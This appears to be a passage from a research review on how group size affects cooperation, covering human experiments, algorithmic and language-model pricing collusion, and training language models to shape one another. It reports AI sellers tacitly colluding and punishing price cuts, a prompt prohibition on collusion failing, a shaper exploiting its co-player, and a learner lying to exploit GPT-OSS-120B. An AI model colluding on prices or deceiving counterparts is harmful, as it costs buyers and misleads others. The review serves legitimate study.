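In further sessions, players used a slider to choose any degree of cooperation. Cooperation was far lower than when players chose between two actions, even though the slider could have helped them build trust in small steps. Too few players were willing to raise their own level first and wait for the others to follow, as a shaper leading by example would have to do.

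### Where cooperation breaks down

*Models of social behaviour based on game theory* (Grujić, 2012) reports an experiment in which 228 people played a prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds in fixed groups of two to five. Players received points from each co-player who cooperated: 7 if they cooperated themselves and 10 if they defected. They received nothing from co-players who defected.

Grujić found that roughly 60 per cent or more of participants cooperated at first, whatever the group size. In pairs, cooperation dipped for about 20 rounds and then climbed past 80 per cent. Cooperation declined in groups of three, four and five, and the three sizes looked much alike.

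Most participants followed a pattern that Grujić calls moody conditional cooperation. After cooperating, they were more likely to cooperate again if more of their co-players had just cooperated. After defecting, they mostly kept defecting, whatever the others did. In pairs, however, people cooperated again almost half the time after defecting, which gave pairs a way to recover that larger groups mostly lacked.

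Groups of three learned to cooperate in Martínez-Martínez and Normann's experiment but not in Grujić's. One possible reason is that Martínez-Martínez and Normann's participants joined a new group about every minute and could apply what they had learned, while Grujić's groups could not start again after losing trust. Participants who can switch at any moment can also respond to a defection almost immediately, which leaves the defector less time to profit.

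In market experiments, collusion breaks down at a similar group size. In a Cournot market, each seller decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Sellers cooperate by holding back output to keep the price high, but each is tempted to sell a little more. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, compared markets with two, three, four and five sellers. They found some collusion with two sellers, while three tended to produce the Nash equilibrium quantity. Markets with four or five were never collusive and typically produced at least that quantity.

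The later paper *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* also lists several experiments with more collusion in smaller markets. In one, collusion increased as the number of sellers fell from six to four and from four to two. Buyers gain when sellers fail to collude, so having more sellers can raise welfare once buyers are counted.

Laboratory experiments may end before people have learned to collude. Earlier researchers found that sellers competed hard for the first 25 to 50 periods but slowly became collusive over 1,200. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2016) repeated the test in *From imitation to collusion* and confirmed the result for two sellers. None of their four-seller markets became permanently collusive, and average output stayed above the Nash level throughout.

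Imitation may contribute to this. All sellers receive the same price, so the seller who produces most earns most in that round, as long as the price exceeds the cost of production. Anyone who copies the most successful seller therefore produces more, although the sellers would earn more as a group by producing less.

### When larger groups give more

Public goods experiments often have the opposite result, mainly because experimenters often fix the return to each member, r/n, so the total return, r, rises with group size. The earlier calculations fixed r instead. The table applies the earlier formulas to both cases, starting from four players and r = 2. The last row assumes very patient players and proportional tit-for-tat.

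| | 4 players | 40 players, return to each member fixed | 40 players, total return fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier r | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Return to each member from one unit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Each player's gain if all give one unit | 1 | 19 | 1 |
| Reciprocators needed among co-players | 2 of 3 | 20 of 39 | 38 of 39 |

Barcelo and Capraro (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, tested both cases with online workers who each made a single decision. In the public goods game, each person had 10 cents, and every cent contributed returned half a cent to each member, whatever the group size. People gave 3.9 cents on average in groups of four and 6.9 in groups of forty. The share who gave nothing fell from 48 to 21 per cent.

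In Barcelo and Capraro's prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator gave up 10 cents to create 30 cents for the other players to share, however many there were. The cooperation rate was 41 per cent in pairs but only 26 per cent in groups of eleven. They infer that group size alone makes cooperation harder, and that larger groups do better only when the benefit of cooperation rises with size or its cost falls.

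Results from repeated public goods games are less consistent. Barcelo and Capraro cite Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), who compared groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100, as evidence that contributions rise slowly with group size. They also cite an analysis of 27 experiments, which found a moderate positive effect that was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Martínez-Martínez and Normann describe a later study of 1,110 people in groups of 10, 40 and 100, which found a significant positive effect.

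Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2015), in *Cooperation in small groups*, compared groups of four and eight that had the same return to each member. The larger groups contributed more when that return was low but less when it was high.

Cooperation does not decline steadily with group size when the total return is fixed, either. *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* reports one-shot games with 4, 20 and 40 players. With a fixed total return, groups of 20 cooperated less, but groups of 40 did not.

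Expectations about others seem to explain much of this variation. *Conditional cooperation and group size* (Li and Noussair, 2025) describes conditional cooperation as the most common behaviour in social dilemmas. Marino Fages measured it by asking people how much they would give for each possible contribution by the rest of the group, and found similar patterns in groups of 3 and 30. Differences in actual cooperation across games came mostly from what people believed the others would do.

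If beliefs are the obstacle, communication should help. Boczoń and colleagues (2024) found that talking improved coordination in repeated dilemmas with up to ten players, as reported by Martínez-Martínez and Normann. But communication also lets people manipulate each other. In *Group size and common value public goods* (2026), each player had private information about how much contributions were worth and could send a message before everyone chose. Players could gain by exaggerating that value, which might persuade others to contribute.

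A larger group has more people to persuade, but each message is less likely to be decisive. In the experiment, people exaggerated more often in larger groups, so the lower chance of being decisive did not discourage them from trying to influence others. Communication still led to more efficient decisions at every group size.

### Paying to punish

People also do shaping that self-interested players would leave to others. In *Altruistic punishment in humans*, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002) let members of four-person groups see what each co-player had contributed and pay to reduce that person's earnings. The groups changed after every round, so a punisher would not meet the same people again and could not profit from teaching them. People punished low contributors anyway. Contributions rose when punishment was allowed and fell when it was not.

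Neither a naive learner nor a self-interested shaper would punish in these conditions, because only strangers benefit from the punishment. Fehr and Gächter suggested that the likely motive was anger at free-riders. Each group had only four members, so the experiment does not show whether people would keep punishing in a large group, where they could leave it to many others.

The simulations by Dong and colleagues suggested that punishing non-punishers could make such a system stable, but people seem unwilling to do this. In the three experiments of *Cooperation in social dilemmas* (Toko Kiyonari and Pat Barclay, 2008), participants rewarded those who had rewarded cooperators and punished those who had not. They neither rewarded people who had punished defectors nor punished people who had failed to. Second-order rewards are therefore much more promising for groups that enforce cooperation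 by rewarding it than for groups that rely on punishment.

### Committed minorities

A coalition can influence people without rewarding or punishing anyone, if the task is to agree on a convention. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, and both proposed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise.

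Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different one. When the confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the group, an average of only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. When they made up 25 to 31 per cent, most of the others adopted the new name in all five groups. In one comparison, one extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

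The researchers' model explains why the change is so sudden. In the model, each person remembers roughly the last 12 meetings and uses whichever name would have matched more often. If the confederates are 15 per cent of the group and nobody else has switched, the new name has a majority in a person's memory by chance about one time in 1,500. At 25 per cent, this happens about one time in 70. Everyone who switches makes the new name more common in other people's memories, and above the tipping point people adopt the new name faster than they return to the original one.

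In the model, the tipping point is close to 24 per cent for any population above a thousand, so the minority needed grows in proportion to the population. The tipping point rises with the length of people's memories but stays well below half. Centola and colleagues do not expect 25 per cent to hold for conventions in general.

This result does not carry over to a social dilemma, because the two games give the majority different incentives. Once enough people use a new name, everyone else gains by using it too, and the convention survives even if the confederates leave. In a public goods game, a minority that always contributes only gives the rest more to exploit. A coalition there has to keep making its cooperation conditional on what others do, or keep rewarding and punishing individuals.

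The stag hunt lies between the two, because hunting is worthwhile if enough others hunt. *Does Group Size Matter for Behavior in Online Trust Dilemmas?* reports on this type of game, also called a trust dilemma. Between 66 and 72 per cent of people cooperated in groups of every size from 4 to 100. This contradicted theories of how players choose between equilibria, which predicted that most people would not cooperate.

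Centola and colleagues' experiment also does not address how to recruit a minority. The confederates worked for the researchers, whereas a self-interested member who promoted a new name would lose money at almost every meeting until the group changed. That member would then earn no more than before if the two names were equally good.

### From people to learning agents

Uncertainty is likely to play the same role among artificial agents with separate owners, since none of them has information about how the others were trained. It should matter much less when agents share parameters. If each of eight co-players has an even chance of reciprocating, the chance that all of them do is 0.4 per cent when they are independent and 50 per cent when they all run the same policy.

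People give more in larger groups in one-shot games, but this effect is less likely to carry over to naive learners. Barcelo and Capraro show that a model in which people care about total welfare predicts larger contributions in larger public goods groups. A naive learner that cares only about its own reward loses half a unit for each unit it gives, whether the group has four members or forty, so it learns to give nothing.

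People also start with an advantage over artificial learners. Most cooperate in the first round and already respond to what others do, while an untrained policy hardly responds at all. So when people fail to cooperate in a group of five, artificial learners with the same incentives may do no better. But artificial learners can play for far longer than even 1,200 periods. Each generation of Souly and colleagues' shapers took roughly 200 million rounds, and with that much time artificial learners could find strategies that people never discover.

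Most of these experiments measure how much people cooperate but don't measure how much one person changes what the others learn. A more direct test would keep the payoffs of Martínez-Martínez and Normann's game, replace one member of each group with a trained shaper, and measure how much the human players' later behaviour changes in groups of two, four and nine.

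## Pricing algorithms and groups of language models

Many companies let software set their prices and adjust them to rivals' prices. When several sellers in a market do this, several learners adapt to one another at once. As in the market experiments with people, cooperation among the sellers means collusion, and each seller is tempted to undercut the rest.

The pricing studies below show how ordinary learners behave in a group when each can respond to the others' past moves. None of the studies examines software designed to steer its rivals' learning.

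### Sellers that learn to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated markets of two to four sellers that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each seller chooses among 15 prices and remembers only the previous round. It keeps a table that estimates how much profit each price will eventually bring, given what everyone charged last time. After each round, it updates one entry:

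new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + γ × best estimate for the next round).

Here α is the learning rate (0.15 in the main experiment) and γ is the discount factor (0.95). A seller usually charges the price with the highest estimated value but sometimes tries a random one, less often as time passes.

The researchers measured collusion by profit gain, which is 0 per cent if sellers earn the competitive profit (that of the one-round Nash equilibrium) and 100 per cent if they earn the monopoly profit. The last column below shows the earlier test for permanent punishment applied to the same market.

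| Sellers | Profit gain | Entries in each seller's table | Lowest γ that sustains the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 3,375 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 64% | about 50,000 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 56% | over 750,000 | 0.56 |

Collusion weakens as sellers are added, but four sellers still earn more than half the possible profit gain. Part of the decline comes from the larger tables, which leave fewer trials for each entry. When Calvano and colleagues let three sellers explore more and learn more slowly, their share of that gain rose to about 75 per cent. Impatience cannot explain the decline, because the discount factor γ, at 0.95, is far above the level collusion requires at every group size.

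To find out what kept prices high, they forced one of two trained sellers to cut its price for a single round. The other seller responded by cutting its own price, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. With three or four sellers, punishment by the other sellers lasted longer and was generally harsher.

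These sellers are naive learners, with no model of how their rivals learn. If low prices regularly follow a price cut, the estimated value of cutting falls, and the seller stops cutting. Reciprocity can therefore arise without learning awareness, although Foerster and colleagues' naive learners, which also remembered one round, ended up defecting. The amount of exploration may help explain the difference. In the main two-seller experiment, random exploration alone gave each table entry about 20 trials.

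Economists disagree about whether such results are real collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites studies that trace similar high prices to insufficient exploration or to the learning rule itself. The punishments are evidence against that explanation here, as is a further test by Calvano and colleagues. When they removed the sellers' memory, profits were only slightly above the competitive level.

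At mid-range settings, two sellers took about 850,000 rounds of learning to settle, equivalent to 97 years of hourly price changes, although prices began to rise much earlier. Once the sellers were trained, a clever opponent could gain very little by exploiting them. Calvano and colleagues left open whether an opponent could exploit the sellers while they were still learning, as a shaper would try to do.

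### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied its effect on margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices. They could not observe which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as more frequent price changes or faster responses to rivals. According to a summary of the research by Clark and Ershov (2023), also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a station counted as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this criterion.

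Petrol stations that adopt pricing software may differ from other stations in ways that also affect margins. To allow for this, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's decision from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent, but found no increase for stations without local competitors. If better demand forecasts were the main cause, those stations should have gained too.

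In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and then by almost 40 per cent. (An earlier version of the study estimated 28 per cent for two-station markets, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) still quotes that figure.) Similarly, in the public goods game with r = 1.5, one player who never reciprocated removed everyone else's reason to contribute.

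Two other findings suggest that the stations learned to avoid competing. After all the stations in a market had adopted the software, each became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020), the earlier version of the paper, reports that margins began to rise only about a year after market-wide adoption. Software that simply competed badly should have raised margins at once.

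The main results combine markets of two and three stations, so they do not show whether the effect weakens as the number of competitors grows. Clark and Ershov add that nobody could observe whether rival stations used the same software. If one supplier's program set all the prices in a market, the stations would be more like a coalition with a shared policy than separate learners.

### Language models as sellers

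Companies have also begun to let language models set prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) mention a small shop where Anthropic's model Claude set the prices, and Delta Airlines' plan to use generative AI for some domestic fares.

A language model can adapt without being trained. In pricing experiments, the model chooses its next price based on a prompt containing past prices and profits and its own notes. Its parameters are fixed, so its policy stays the same while the prompt changes. Rivals can influence the model's next price, but this does not shape learning in the sense used so far.

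Keppo and colleagues placed two to five copies of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, in a simulated market. They prompted each copy to value future profits. They ran the market ten times at each group size, for up to 1,000 rounds per run.

Keppo and colleagues report prices 22 per cent above the competitive level with two sellers, 36 per cent with three, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. All four percentages use a competitive price of 1.47, the two-seller value in Calvano and colleagues' market. Adding sellers to that market lowers the competitive price. The last two columns below correct for this, assuming that Keppo and colleagues used the same demand formula and left its other settings unchanged.

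| Sellers | Average price | Rounds to converge | Competitive price at that size | Price above that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 195 | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 208 | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 542 | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | Not within 1,000 | 1.31 | 15% |

By this measure, three sellers charged the full monopoly price for a market of their size, and five still charged well above the competitive price. But collusion was weaker in the larger groups. Two sellers achieved 73 per cent of the possible price rise, four achieved 42 per cent and five achieved 26 per cent.

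The test for convergence also becomes stricter as the group grows. It requires all prices to stay within 5 per cent of the lowest for 100 rounds in a row, which is harder for five sellers than for two, even if each seller is equally steady. (For the five-seller markets, the average is of the lowest price in the final round.)

Differences between sellers weakened collusion even when there were only two. When one of them maximised only immediate profit, prices were 10 per cent above the competitive level instead of 22 per cent. When one had no access to its rival's past prices, prices were 7 per cent above that level. A language model paired with a Q-learning seller never reached a stable price. A large market is more likely to contain such differences, but Keppo and colleagues tested them only with two sellers.

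### Four sellers from different companies

Lee kept the number of sellers at four and varied which models they used. The models were the cheapest versions of Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Each of 11 combinations played 20 markets of 200 rounds. Lee used the same market and measure of profit gain as Calvano and colleagues' simulations, in which four Q-learning sellers reached 56 per cent.

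Four Claude sellers reached a profit gain of 79 per cent, four Gemini sellers 72 per cent and four DeepSeek sellers 24 per cent. Four GPT sellers had a profit gain of −15 per cent, mostly because their prices drifted so high that customers left the market. The choice of model therefore affected profit gain more than the change from two to four sellers had with Q-learning.

The high prices seem to depend less on punishment than among Q-learning sellers. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.05. They lowered their prices for about 30 rounds, then almost stopped changing them. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers cut their price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time and Claude sellers 18 per cent.

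A seller trained to maximise profit might therefore exploit them. Lee calculates that a seller that drops its price to 1.50 while three rivals hold the monopoly price raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round and cuts each rival's to 0.08. It can keep that gain if the rivals seldom respond. Most of the undercutting in the experiment was much smaller, though, and a large cut might provoke a stronger response.

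Mixing models did not consistently reduce collusion. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached 92 per cent, more than either model did alone, but markets where every seller used a different model averaged only 2 per cent. Unlike models from different companies, four copies of one model start with the same policy, much like agents with shared parameters, and this may help them find a common price.

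There was also free-riding in the mixed markets. Markets with Gemini tended to have higher prices because Gemini started and stopped at the highest prices. Yet it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek when it shared a market with them, because they charged a few cents less and took more of the customers. Lee compares this to older theories of price leadership, in which the firm that holds up the price benefits its rivals more than itself. A shaper whose work benefits the whole group likewise helps its rivals more than itself.

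These experiments do not test targeted punishment, because a price cut affects every rival. They also leave open whether instructions can prevent collusion. Keppo and colleagues found that telling models to avoid collusion changed their behaviour, but Lee describes a 2026 study of two-seller markets in which a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion and outside enforcement did.

### Training language models to shape one another

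Two studies from late 2025 trained the models' parameters, so they bear more directly on opponent shaping. Both tested only two players.

Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a shaper against one naive learner in five games. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In chicken, each player wants the other to give way, but both do badly if neither gives way. The last game in the table is a prisoner's dilemma in which the researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation.

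| Game | Each of two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

As with M-FOS, the outcome depended on the shaper's objective. The shaper exploited its co-player in the first three games and brought about cooperation in the last two. A naive learner given the shaper's extra memory did not produce these effects.

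In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the co-player earned less than the 1 per round it could have guaranteed by always defecting, so it had failed to learn its best reply. The shaper brought this about by reducing its own cooperation in stages while the co-player kept cooperating. With further training, the co-player might have discovered that defecting earned more. In a group, a shaper would have to keep several learners from discovering this.

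The shaper's memory would also need a new design. Its prompt lists how often each combination of moves has occurred, and the number of possible combinations rises from four with two players to 1,024 with ten. Recording only the shaper's own move and the number of co-players who cooperated would reduce this to 20, but the shaper could no longer tell who had defected, so it could not target its response.

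In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues used Advantage Alignment, the method from the Commons Harvest and InvestESG experiments. They first trained several open models with ordinary reinforcement learning, each against copies of itself. The models ended up playing greedily in all three test games, even where they had begun by cooperating.

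They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with Advantage Alignment. In a prisoner's dilemma with disguised action names, the agents averaged 2.96 per round, compared with 1.0 when trained without the shaping term. In a game about dividing items that the players value differently, they averaged 109.8, or 86 per cent of the maximum for the pair, while greedy players averaged 82.5. In a third game, where players exchanged messages before dividing coins, the agents averaged 41.6, compared with 27.5 for greedy players.

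Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and all three attempts to train another model, Olmo 3, failed in the message game.

In the most relevant test, a new learner trained in the message game against a trained agent whose parameters were frozen. The learner came to cooperate because the agent punished greedy proposals and later returned to cooperation. Another learner trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model that also had fixed parameters and used little reasoning. That learner came to exploit the model, sometimes by lying about which player had the stronger claim to the coins.

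An agent that has stopped learning can therefore still influence what a co-player learns, provided that its policy rewards cooperation. One such agent may be enough in a pair but could fail in a group of ten, where a single agent using proportional tit-for-tat was not enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

Testing this with language models should be practical. Both studies left the underlying model unchanged and trained only adapters, which are small sets of added parameters. One copy of a model could therefore serve four or five separate learners, each with its own adapter. These learners would not share trained parameters, which would avoid the main uncertainty in the larger Advantage Alignment experiments. They would still start out alike, so they might cooperate more easily than agents built by different companies.
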